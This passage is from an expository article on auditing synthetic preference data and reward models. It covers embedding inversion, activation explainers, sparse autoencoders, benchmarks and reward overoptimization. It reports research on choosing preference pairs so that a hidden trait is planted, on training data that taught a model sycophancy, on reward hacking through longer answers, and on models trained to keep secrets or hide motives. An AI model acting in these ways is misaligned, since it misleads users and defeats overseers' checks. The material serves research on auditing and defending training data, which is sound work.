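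But ordinary preference pairs can also carry a hidden trait. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, select pairs from existing datasets without changing a word. For a prompt *p*, a preferred response *r*⁺, a rejected response *r*⁻ and an instruction *s*, such as "reply in Spanish", they compute

*w* = [log P(*r*⁺ | *p*, *s*) − log P(*r*⁻ | *p*, *s*)] − [log P(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log P(*r*⁻ | *p*)]

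which measures how much the instruction shifts a language model towards the preferred response. They keep the pairs with the highest scores. A model trained on the selection answered in Spanish, though the data contained no Spanish, and selections for other traits worked across different families of models.

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this as the sum of many weak correlations. Suppose each pair pushes a model towards or away from the trait by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and selection raises the average push to 0.05. Over 100 pairs, the expected total is 5 and the random variation is about 10, so even someone who could measure the push would not notice the effect of selection. Over 25,000 pairs, the expected total is 1,250 and the random variation is only about 158.

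Such a signal can arise without anyone planting it. The Olmo 3 pairs that rank a large model's responses above a small model's should teach a model to write better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested what else these pairs teach. Blank and colleagues challenged models' correct answers to 1,000 factual questions with messages such as "Are you sure?" and counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer. Olmo 3 switched 12% of the time before training on its preference pairs and 32% afterwards. The rate was 35% when it was trained only on the pairs from the large and small models, and 0.6% when the labels on those pairs were reversed.

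A careful reader of this data would probably have predicted the opposite. Preferred responses agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When exactly one response in a pair accepted a user's false claim, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues also used the model's internal vectors to find the pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy, but removing up to 60,000 of them did not reduce it.

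The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues repeated the training with other pairs of source models, the logarithm of each pair's ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. Measuring this ratio requires testing the two source models, but not reading any preference pairs. So readable text is not enough to make a dataset trustworthy, and for this fault, testing the source models gave more useful evidence than reading the text.

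Hu and colleagues suggest another way to examine a whole dataset, which is to search for the system prompt that would best account for it. On the number lists, the search identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also often recovered sycophantic or malicious prompts from preference pairs selected by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method, and almost always returned generic prompts for random pairs. The search requires the probability that a language model assigns to each response, so it could run on the parent pairs of a LENS dataset but not on the synthetic pairs.

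### What the parent pairs would still show

A developer who uses LENS can at least read the 1,000 parent pairs, which would take one person about 33 hours at two minutes each. Correcting a parent label before training the VAE also corrects every synthetic copy.

Readers would be able to see most wrong human labels as easily as in any other dataset, and several of them could vote on the doubtful ones. They would also see errors in how the parent pairs were collected or scored. If UltraFeedback's bad answers with perfect scores had been the winners in a LENS dataset, Argilla's staff could have found them the same way, before LENS made more pairs from them.

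Reading the parent pairs can reveal an unwanted criterion, but not how strongly the synthetic pairs reinforce it. For example, someone could run Movva and colleagues' method on the full HH-RLHF dataset, learn that annotators marked down uncertainty, and look for this in the parent pairs. A dislike of uncertainty applies across many prompts, so the VAE would probably keep it even while losing the details of particular answers. The head could then learn this dislike more strongly than it would from the parent pairs alone.

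Readers could not see a diffuse signal like the one in the Olmo 3 pairs by reading the parents, but such a signal is probably less dangerous at this scale. Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 pairs to reproduce the full effect, and Feng and colleagues found that repeating a small dataset was a poor substitute for new examples. Synthetic copies of 1,000 parents are closer to repetition than to new data. The risk would be greater if a developer started with many more parents, especially if the labels depended on which model wrote each response.

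Reading the parent pairs can't reveal errors that arise after they enter the VAE. The noise could be ten times too large, or a script could match preferred vectors from one prompt with rejected vectors from another. The script could also save the preferred and rejected vectors in the wrong order for half of the synthetic pairs.

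## Ways to audit training vectors that nobody can read

A developer can catch most of these mistakes by recording how the program made each synthetic pair. The record should include the parent pair, the random seed, the noise level and the exact versions of the language model, the VAE and the script. With those, anyone can rerun the procedure and get the same vectors, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Each record takes up a few hundred bytes, compared with about 16,000 bytes for a single vector of 4,096 numbers.

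The developer can use the records to regenerate a hundred random pairs with the intended settings and compare them with the stored file. If the noise was ten times too large, or the script matched vectors from different prompts, the two sets will differ. The records would also show which of the two noise levels in the LENS paper produced the reported scores. Swapped labels are even easier to find. If the vector marked as preferred is usually closer to the rejected parent than to the preferred one, the script probably saved the vectors in the wrong order.

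Regenerating a vector confirms only that the program did what the developer intended. The developer can read the parent pair and see what a person judged, but cannot see how the noise changed that pair.

### Tracing a bad score to its source

If the finished head gives a high score to an obviously bad summary, influence functions can help to find out why. They estimate how the loss on a chosen test pair would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

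change ≈ −∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(training pair)

Here ∇*L* lists how a pair's loss changes with each of the head's weights, and *H* describes the curvature of the total training loss. If the head is only a weighted sum and we leave out *H*, a training pair pushes the head towards the wrong answer on a test pair when its difference (preferred vector minus rejected) points away from the test pair's. The calculation needs no text, so it works on synthetic pairs.

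*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions detected labellers' biases in preference datasets and could guide non-expert labellers towards experts' judgements.

A developer using LENS should add up the influence of each parent pair and all its copies. Suppose a wrongly judged parent pair and its seven copies each raise the test loss by 0.01, while an unrelated pair raises it by 0.03. The unrelated pair would come first in a ranking of single pairs. In a ranking of families, the wrongly judged pair's family would come first with a total of 0.08, and the developer could then read the two responses in the parent pair.

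The formula assumes that training reached a minimum, but the LENS head stops early. The formula also misses part of each parent's effect, because the VAE learned from the parent pair too. A more reliable check is to leave out a suspect parent, retrain both networks and score the bad summary again. At the speed reported for LENS, this takes about 24 minutes, so a developer could check ten suspects in four hours. These checks need a test pair whose correct order is known, so they can't find a fault that nobody has noticed.

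### What distances can show

The simplest statistical audit finds the real embeddings nearest to each synthetic vector. LENS has no such check.

Alaa and colleagues (2022), in *How Faithful Is Your Synthetic Data?*, propose three scores for invented examples of any kind:

- Fidelity starts from the region that holds the most typical real examples, say 90% of them, and counts the share of synthetic examples inside it. A perfect generator would score 90%. A higher score means that it sticks to safe, typical cases.
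- Coverage reverses the roles and counts the share of real examples that fall where synthetic examples are typical.
- Authenticity is the share of synthetic examples that are not near-copies. A synthetic example counts as a copy if it lies closer to its nearest real example than that real example lies to any other.

Measuring fidelity and coverage could show that LENS mostly produces variations on one kind of response, such as long answers, and hardly any on refusals. A developer who relies on inherited labels should read authenticity in the opposite way from usual and want synthetic vectors to fail the test. If a LENS vector passes and its nearest real example is its parent, it is farther from the parent than the nearest other real response is.

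None of the three scores depends on which response people preferred, so reversing every label in the dataset would not change the scores for the whole set of vectors.

Another common audit is to train a classifier to tell real vectors from synthetic ones, on the theory that good synthetic data should be hard to spot. A simple linear check could spot every LENS vector, since they all lie in the same 64-dimensional subspace, but the developer couldn't tell from this whether the noise did any harm. The developer would learn more by comparing the synthetic vectors with the VAE's noise-free reconstructions of real responses, because the two differ only in the noise.

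Distances are most useful for deciding which pairs to discard. One rule keeps a copy of a preferred response only if that response is still the nearest real one and the copy has moved no more than 10% of the way towards the rejected response. In an example with two dimensions instead of 4,096, the preferred response A is at (4, 3), the rejected response B is at (1, −1), and a response C to some other prompt is at (4, 5). A and B are 5 apart, so the rule keeps a copy of A only if it has moved at most 0.5 towards B and is still closer to A than to B or C.

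| Copy of A | Distance from A | Nearest real response | Movement towards B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4.8, 2.4) | 1.0 | A | 0% | Keep |
| (3.4, 2.2) | 1.0 | A | 20% | Discard |
| (4.2, 4.6) | 1.6 | C | −28% | Discard |

The first two copies moved equally far, so a rule based on distance alone would treat them the same. The third now resembles an answer to a different question, although its move away from B looks safe. Copies of B need the same rule in reverse. In 4,096 dimensions, random noise seldom moves a vector far in any one direction, so if many copies fail, the VAE is probably shifting them systematically.

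The 10% limit is arbitrary. A developer could test it by training one head on the pairs the rule keeps and another on the same number of pairs chosen at random. A deeper problem is that B is only one of many worse responses A could turn into. The false summary without the word "not" isn't in the dataset, so the rule can't measure movement towards it.

### Recovering text from a vector

Inversion recovers text from an embedding, so it would give people something to read. Researchers developed it mainly to study privacy, because companies store embeddings of private documents and often assume nobody can turn them back into words.

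The best-known method for recovering text from an embedding is vec2text, which John Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses two trained networks. The first turns the embedding into a rough guess at the text. The second improves the guess over several rounds, each time using the current guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. In the best case, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

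Results vary widely with the embedder and the text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text for three embedders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Exact recovery ranged from 11% to 25% for general instructions and from 15% to 47% for health instructions, which may be easier because so many use the same phrasing. The second network alone took 28 to 48 hours to train on five GPUs. A LENS developer would have to retrain both networks for Llama's final-layer vectors, and the method might not work as well on them.

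ZSInvert, introduced in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025), recovers text from embeddings without training a new inverter for every embedder. A language model writes a text one token at a time, and the method keeps the 30 partial texts whose embeddings are closest in direction to the target embedding. The language model then writes variations on the best result, guided by the same comparison. Finally, a small correction model, trained once and reused for every embedder, combines several attempts into one text.

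On 32-token passages, the recovered texts scored between 50 and 60 on word overlap, where 100 means the same words in any order. They usually kept the subject but lost precision. A sentence about weight loss after stomach surgery came back nearly intact, but a list of rules on using phones while driving came back as the garbled statement that "a school zone prohibition is required".

Word overlap is a poor measure for auditing preferences. A reconstruction that dropped only "not" from "I've decided not to quit my job" would score 92 out of 100, even though it reverses the meaning.

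Noise makes inversion harder, so people have proposed adding it to stored embeddings as a defence. Zhang and colleagues note that vec2text fails on noisy embeddings if it was trained only on clean ones. ZSInvert is more robust, and its scores hardly changed with noise of 0.01 in every entry. With noise of 0.1 they fell to between 30 and 38, but that much noise also made the embeddings useless for searching documents. For an embedding with 768 entries and a length of 1, these noise levels amount to movements of about 0.28 and 2.8. A LENS developer could compare the movement of each copy with these figures by dividing the distance it moved by the length of its parent's embedding, though the comparison would be rough because the LENS decoder concentrates the movement in a few directions.

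SIPIT, the inversion method of Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers texts exactly, but it needs the internal vectors at every position in the text, which is more than LENS keeps. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one produces a matching vector. It then finds each later token in the same way, using the tokens it has already recovered. The order in which it tries tokens makes this practical. On a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered all 50 ten-token prompts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position, which took around nine minutes per prompt.

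SIPIT tolerates some error, as long as each vector is off by less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. But LENS keeps only the last vector, which depends on the whole prompt and response, so SIPIT can't recover the text one token at a time. The last vector still identifies its text in principle, because different texts almost surely have different last vectors, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of the text to future work.

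Unlike someone trying to read stolen embeddings, a LENS developer knows the prompt and the parent response. They can start from summary A, try 50 plausible substitutes for each of its 100 words, and check whether any of the 5,000 edited summaries has an embedding closer to the synthetic vector than A's own. This takes 5,000 passes through the language model and no training. If A stays closest, as the original prompt mostly did in Mishra and colleagues' search, that is mildly reassuring about the label. However, the search would miss any edit that changed several words together.

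### A round trip that people can judge

Recovered text is worth showing to people only if it represents the vector reasonably well. The frozen language model can test this, since it computes an embedding for any text. A round-trip audit would work like this:

1. Recover a text from each vector in a synthetic pair.
2. Run the prompt and each recovered text through the language model to get a new embedding.
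3. Measure the gap between the new embedding and the synthetic vector, and compare it with the distance from the synthetic vector to its parent.
4. If both gaps are small, show the prompt and the two recovered texts to a person who knows neither the label nor the parent pair, and ask which text is better.

Suppose a synthetic copy lies 1.0 from the embedding of summary A. If the recovered text's embedding lies 0.6 from the copy, the recovered text represents the copy better than A does. If that distance is 3.0 instead, the inversion has failed, and the developer could learn nothing about the synthetic pair from a person's opinion of the text.

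Checking the gap works very well on real vectors. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) inverted GPT-2's final-layer vectors at every position of ten-token prompts. With generous settings, they recovered 97.5% of the prompts exactly. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude smaller for correct recoveries than for wrong ones, so they could flag a failure without seeing the original text.

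Synthetic vectors would not separate so cleanly, because no text matches them exactly and every gap is above zero. In the GPT-2 experiment, the words that carry the subject were almost always right, and most errors were in common function words. Those include "not", so text recovered from a vector could get the subject right and still reverse the meaning.

The developer should therefore also audit some real pairs, and some pairs that the VAE has reconstructed without noise, as controls. If people agree with the labels on 78% of real pairs when they read the original texts, but on only 65% when they read recovered versions, inversion has lowered agreement by 13 points. Agreement of 63% on synthetic pairs would then not be alarming, but 52% would. With 200 pairs of each kind, the margin of error on each figure is about 7 points, so the audit would detect a serious fault in the labels but not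 a small one.

The results would also make the dataset look better than it is, because people only see the pairs that invert well, which are probably the ones closest to real text. The developer should report how many pairs failed to invert well, along with how people judged the rest.

ZSInvert takes 90 seconds per passage, so inverting both vectors in 200 pairs would take ten hours on one GPU. The embedders in the ZSInvert study are much smaller than Llama, so a LENS audit would take longer, but it would still cost far less than collecting the original labels.

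### Describing vectors in words

An activation explainer is a language model trained to describe another model's internal vectors. Because it doesn't reconstruct the text behind a vector, it could in principle provide some information about a vector that no text produces.

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about vectors. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples, each containing one or more vectors and a question with a known answer. Some questions were about the system prompt, some asked for a yes or no (such as whether a review is positive), and others asked the oracle to predict nearby words. A developer could give an oracle a synthetic vector and ask whether the writer has decided to quit.

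Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep a secret. When the secret was a word that the model hinted at but never wrote, the oracle named it 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. When the secret was a hidden instruction, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, against 52%. These tasks are hard, but a developer can't rely on a single answer with error rates this high. The oracles also tend to guess instead of expressing uncertainty, because nobody trained them to express it.

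LENS keeps only one vector, which makes auditing harder. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. The oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when it had only the last token's vector and 2.10 when it had the vectors from the last 50 tokens.

Asking an oracle the same question several times helps identify its more reliable answers. On the secret-word task, answers based on a single token's vector were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept only the items where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained. Such agreement is weaker evidence for synthetic vectors, because all ten answers come from the same oracle, which could repeat the same wrong answer when given a vector unlike any in its training.

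The other main kind, the natural language autoencoder, has a built-in check. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a vector into a written description, and the other rebuilds the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilding. The usual measure of accuracy is the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the second model always returns the average vector and 1 if it rebuilds every vector perfectly. The trained autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

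The descriptions have already helped people find bad training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its internal vectors repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language, well before the answer began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect, and then find, training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. A LENS developer could follow a similar hint back to the parent pairs.

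Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more systematic test, in which an automated auditor without access to the training data looked for a hidden motive in a model. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and under 3% of the time without them.

The descriptions are much more accurate about themes than about details. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with only 24% of claims about specific details. A description of a synthetic summary might therefore be right that somebody is thinking about leaving a job but wrong about their decision, which determines the label.

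Imprecise reconstruction may explain why small changes are hard to describe. With 70% of the variance explained, the rebuilt vector still misses the original by about 55% of the typical distance between a vector and the average. If a LENS copy has moved less than that from its parent, the same description may fit both equally well.

Accurate rebuilding also doesn't show that a description is true. An autoencoder's training normally starts from reasonable summaries of texts, written by Claude. In an August 2026 experiment, researchers instead started one from deliberately false descriptions. After training, it explained 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for one started normally, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even for the normal one, only 7.6% of statements were plausible. Both were built on a seven-billion-parameter model with less training data than usual, so they were probably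 worse than the best autoencoders. But their similar scores show that the second model can learn to rebuild vectors from false statements, as long as the statements vary with the text in a regular way.

The round-trip audit is less prone to this weakness because the frozen language model that computes the new embedding hasn't been trained to interpret the inverter's mistakes.

Off-manifold vectors add a further difficulty because an explainer is trained on vectors that real texts produced, with no example where the right answer is that no text fits. Given an unfamiliar vector, it will still write a fluent description, most likely of the familiar text whose vector is most similar. It could therefore describe summary A accurately when given a noisy synthetic copy of A, whether the noise had no effect or blurred the point that made A the better summary.

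A test from March 2026 supports this worry. Researchers gave an oracle vectors from short passages with identical wording. Some passages came from answers to complete questions, and others from answers to questions missing a necessary fact. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It seems to have responded to the words and missed the difference in context.

Both kinds of explainer also rescale a vector before reading it, so their explanations can't reveal whether its length is wrong. Neither was trained on final-layer vectors in these studies, so a developer would have to train a new one for LENS. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a day and a half on 16 GPUs to train one for a 27-billion-parameter model.

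A developer who wants to try an explainer should include vectors that are known to be bad, such as those from the Gaussian sampling that made the LENS reward model worse. If the descriptions of those vectors are as fluent and sensible as the descriptions of LENS vectors, a sensible description is no evidence that a LENS vector is good.

### Which features drive the score

Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to find what annotators preferred, can also break a reward model's score down into named features.

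Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build a reward model called SARM on such features. It takes the last token's vector from the middle layer of a language model, converts it into feature strengths *z*, and computes the score as

*r* = *z*₁*w*₁ + *z*₂*w*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*w*ₘ

where each *w* is a learned weight. For a vector with 4,096 entries there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. Anyone can therefore list what raised or lowered a particular score. A feature for harmful advice has a negative weight, for instance, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight. SARM's best version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above GPT-4.1 at 72.3, so this kind of transparency need not make a reward model worse.

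A developer could use a sparse autoencoder to compare the features of a synthetic LENS vector with those of its parent. If a copy of a harmless summary activates the feature for harmful advice, the developer can discard that copy. A vector that the features can't rebuild accurately is also suspect. The developer would have to train the autoencoder on final-layer vectors from the same frozen Llama model.

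Feature names need checking. GPT-4o named one of SARM's positive features "ethical considerations", but the texts that activate it include the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", so the feature may partly reward polite endings. A reader can discover this because the examples are real texts. When a synthetic vector activates the feature, there is no text to show which meaning applies, if either does.

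Features can be more informative about the whole dataset than about single pairs. *SparseRM* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find the directions most relevant to preference, projects each response onto them, and fits a small reward model to the projections. A developer could fit one such model to the real pairs and another to the real and synthetic pairs together, then compare the weights. If the weight on a feature for refusals doubles, the synthetic pairs have strengthened the preference for refusing. The developer can then read real responses that activate the feature and decide whether the stronger preference is desirable.

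Reading the parent pairs alone can't show this. But the comparison works only for qualities that the features capture. If no feature responds to whether a summary is true, the comparison will not show that the synthetic pairs have weakened the preference for truth.

### Readable text with the same effect

A last approach is to look for readable text that would have the same effect as the unreadable data. SALVE, a prompt search by Hu and colleagues, does this for text datasets. It starts with a soft prompt, a set of freely adjustable vectors that replace the embeddings of a prompt's words. Training adjusts these vectors until the language model's behaviour fits the dataset. SALVE then has the same model put the soft prompt into words, and searches over many wordings for the one that works best.

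SALVE can't run on synthetic pairs, but a developer could apply the same idea to a LENS head and search for examples instead of an instruction. For a head that is only a weighted sum, one training step on all the synthetic pairs moves the weights in the direction of

Σ (1 − *p*) Δ

where Δ is the preferred vector minus the rejected one in each pair, and *p* is the probability the head gives to the labelled order. The developer could search a large pool of real responses for 200 pairs whose total points as nearly as possible in the same direction, and then read them. If the chosen pairs mostly favour long answers over short ones, the synthetic data are probably teaching the head to prefer length.

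Many sets of 200 pairs would fit almost equally well, and the match holds only for the head's weights at one point in training. A developer should therefore repeat the search with separate pools of responses and at several points in training, and take seriously only the patterns that keep appearing.

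## Testing the trained reward model on real text

A developer could reply that none of this auditing is necessary, because people can read the ordinary responses that the finished head scores and judge whether it ranks them well. If it does, it hardly matters whether the training vectors meant anything. Developers have to test behaviour anyway, because reading the training data can miss faults such as the sycophancy that the Olmo 3 pairs taught.

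Scores on real text are the evidence that matters, but they are useful only if someone knows which test response is better and the test responses resemble those the reward model will score in use. The published tests of LENS have problems with both conditions.

### What a gold reward model can show

A gold reward model takes little compute, scores consistently, and usually reflects much more information than the head it is used to evaluate. It detects gross failures well. For example, when Gaussian sampling ruined the head, the Skywork scores fell at every step.

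A gold model can't reveal a mistake that it shares with the reward model being tested. Suppose a gold model's score is the true quality of a response plus half a point for every extra 100 words. If augmentation leads a reward head to pick responses that are 100 words longer and 0.2 points worse, the gold score rises by 0.3.

Reward models with a common origin are more likely to share mistakes. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared how ten public reward models ranked the same one-word answers. Models with similar places on a benchmark's leaderboard ranked the answers similarly, and slightly more so if they shared a base language model. Some Skywork models are built on Llama 3.1 8B, which also supplied the main LENS embeddings, so a Skywork model built on Google's Gemma 2 would be safer for evaluating a LENS head.

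The meaning of a gold score also depends on who labelled the training pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one gold model both to label the pairs and to grade the results, so its scores were correct by definition. In the LENS experiments, people labelled the parent pairs and Skywork graded the results. A head could therefore come to agree more with Skywork and less with the people whose choices it was supposed to learn. This is a real possibility, because the loss curves that Tao and colleagues fitted to human-labelled pairs were worse with augmentation.

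The main figures are also averages, so they can hide worse results on one kind of prompt, and a few extreme scores can shift them a lot. The share of prompts on which Skywork scores the augmented head's pick higher would be less sensitive to extreme scores.

GPT-4's verdict in favour of LENS is a partial check on Skywork because GPT-4 is a different model, but model judges tend to share some biases, such as favouring long answers.

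### Benchmarks with known answers

A benchmark replaces the gold model with test responses whose correct ranking is already known. The best documented is probably *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

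Correct responses were identified differently for each subject. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate. For exact instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", a program checked the response. People checked every maths item by hand. Another set of questions has several right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"), and a reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any one right answer.

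The best model in the published results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on exact instructions. The first Llama and Gemma versions of Skywork scored 73.1 and 75.8 overall, and both scored just over 40 on exact instructions. A judge with a score that low would often fail to detect that a head had become worse at picking responses that follow instructions.

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers correct responses regardless of their style. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses the benchmark to study biased reward models, each right and wrong response comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In the "normal" comparisons, both responses have the same style. In the "hard" ones, the wrong response is more elaborate. The original paper, *RM-Bench* (2024), tested nearly 40 reward models and found that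 even the best struggled to beat guessing when style favored the wrong response. The hard comparisons would be a particularly good test of a LENS head, because a 16-number code probably keeps length and format while losing the details that make an answer correct.

Tao and colleagues report no results on either benchmark, though the design of LENS would allow it. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) also trained a reward head on frozen last-token embeddings, and they evaluated it on five public benchmarks. Using several is wise because benchmarks can rank models differently. Among three older models in their comparison, Starling-RM-34B had the lowest score on RewardBench 2 and the highest on RMB.

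### Shortcuts and unfamiliar preferences

A reward model can pass a test by relying on a feature that accompanies good answers but doesn't make them good. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confident wording and stock phrases among the common shortcuts. Models learn these shortcuts partly because they have too little data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) explains that a limited set of preferences can't separate the intended reward function from wrong ones that fit the same choices. The LENS head has an extreme form of this problem.

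Benchmarks can contain shortcuts too. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a program that searches text datasets for surface features that predict the label. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, one kind of apologetic refusal always had the same label, so a reward model could get those items right without recognising harm. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, many of the wrong responses could be identified by their length and formatting. The program found nothing significant among 95 candidate features in the exact-instruction part, which makes that part more convincing, although it could have missed a subtler cue.

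A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), makes some shortcuts useless by changing which response is right. Zhou and Li started with four responses to the same request, written in different styles, and had language models write a new prompt to suit each one. In an example about the meaning of "armed robbery", the formal, terse response is best for a prompt that asks for a precise legal definition, while the casual, wordy one is best for a prompt that asks for an explanation suitable for a workshop with teenagers. A reward model that always prefers the same style must fail on some of the prompts.

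The best of 24 reward models ranked 70% of RMGAP's pairs correctly, and the highest accuracy at picking the right response from all four was 49%. The benchmark is limited because language models wrote the prompts and did most of the checking, and people inspected only a fifth of the items. The result still matters for LENS because its improvement most plausibly comes from assuming that good responses differ from bad ones in much the same way across prompts, and RMGAP consists of cases where that assumption fails. Testing a head on both HH-RLHF and RMGAP would show whether augmentation raised its accuracy on the first while lowering it on those cases.

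### How well benchmark scores predict results

A good benchmark predicts fairly well how a reward model will perform in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. A model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices.

The link between RewardBench 2 scores and results is much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model against 17 reward models. Reward models that were built on a model closely related to it and trained on similar prompts gave about equally good results, although their scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Those built on a different base often gave poor results even when they had high scores. A LENS developer should therefore use the head to train the model that supplied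 its embeddings.

Accuracy was a poor guide in other studies too. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasoning. Their accuracy on a set of human preferences correlated at only 0.37 with the results of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.95 for a score that also included whether the reasoning was sound. A LENS head writes no reasoning, so a developer can't improve its test in this way. In experiments for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a language model trained against a seven-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores mainly by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' rankings on its benchmark correlated with their rankings in use at 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. The correlations were lower for two other personalised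 benchmarks.

Accuracy is a poor guide partly because it counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some errors do no harm in training and a few help. If a reward model ranks two bad responses in the wrong order but scores a good one above both, best-of-N still picks the good one. Measures that weight errors by the harm they do usually predicted the results of training better than accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

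### Why harder selection finds the errors

Suppose one response in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the reward model score it above all others, however bad the response is. A test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about two such responses, which would change the measured accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The chance that best-of-N picks such a response rises with N.

| Responses per prompt (N) | Divergence from the original model | Chance of picking a faulty response |
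|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | over 99.9% |

The middle column is ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, a standard measure of how far selection moves the chosen responses from the language model's normal output. Reinforcement learning also shifts the output, and it can make a faulty phrase more common with every round.

Gao and colleagues measured the damage. They trained reward models of different sizes on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, then selected harder and harder against them. The reward models' own scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N, the improvement in gold score followed

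gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* is the square root of the divergence, *α* reflects how fast selection helps at first, and *β* how fast the errors catch up. They chose this formula from experiments with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Under the formula, a head that leads at best-of-16 can trail at larger N. If one head has *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2 and another has *α* = 1.2 and *β* = 0.32, the second gains slightly more at N = 16 (1.04 against 0.99) but much less at N = 1,000 (1.03 against 1.25). LENS might have changed a head in this way or in the opposite way, and Tao and colleagues' main tests can't distinguish the two because they all used N = 16.

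Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. Error of this kind slows improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues concluded that some errors must have a different distribution or a different cause.

They also found that training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially. This shows that a larger training set isn't enough to protect a reward model from hard selection, though it doesn't show that LENS must fail, because LENS adds variation as well as repetition.

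*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the same pattern in a comparison of three reward models trained on 40,000 pairs, with N up to 405. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored its own picks higher than the other two models scored theirs, but the gold model gave the Bradley–Terry picks the lowest scores of the three sets.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the best N for each, up to 8,192. A curve based on the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in the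 peak gain, and one based on the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. Under either curve, each further improvement takes many times more data.

With 1,000 comparisons, the natural logarithm is 6.9, but the divergence at best-of-16 is only 1.8. By this rule, the LENS tests stopped long before a shortage of judgements would have become the main constraint. The theory also sets an upper limit that depends on the number of real comparisons, so synthetic pairs can't raise it. This limit deserves some scepticism because the proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, while a real reward model is useful because it can learn about one response from similar ones.

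### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A test set contains only the responses someone thought to include. Christian and colleagues avoided this limit by testing every possible one-token response. They had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for the Llama 3 models and 256,000 for the Gemma models. The method needs no training data and no prior guess about what might be wrong.

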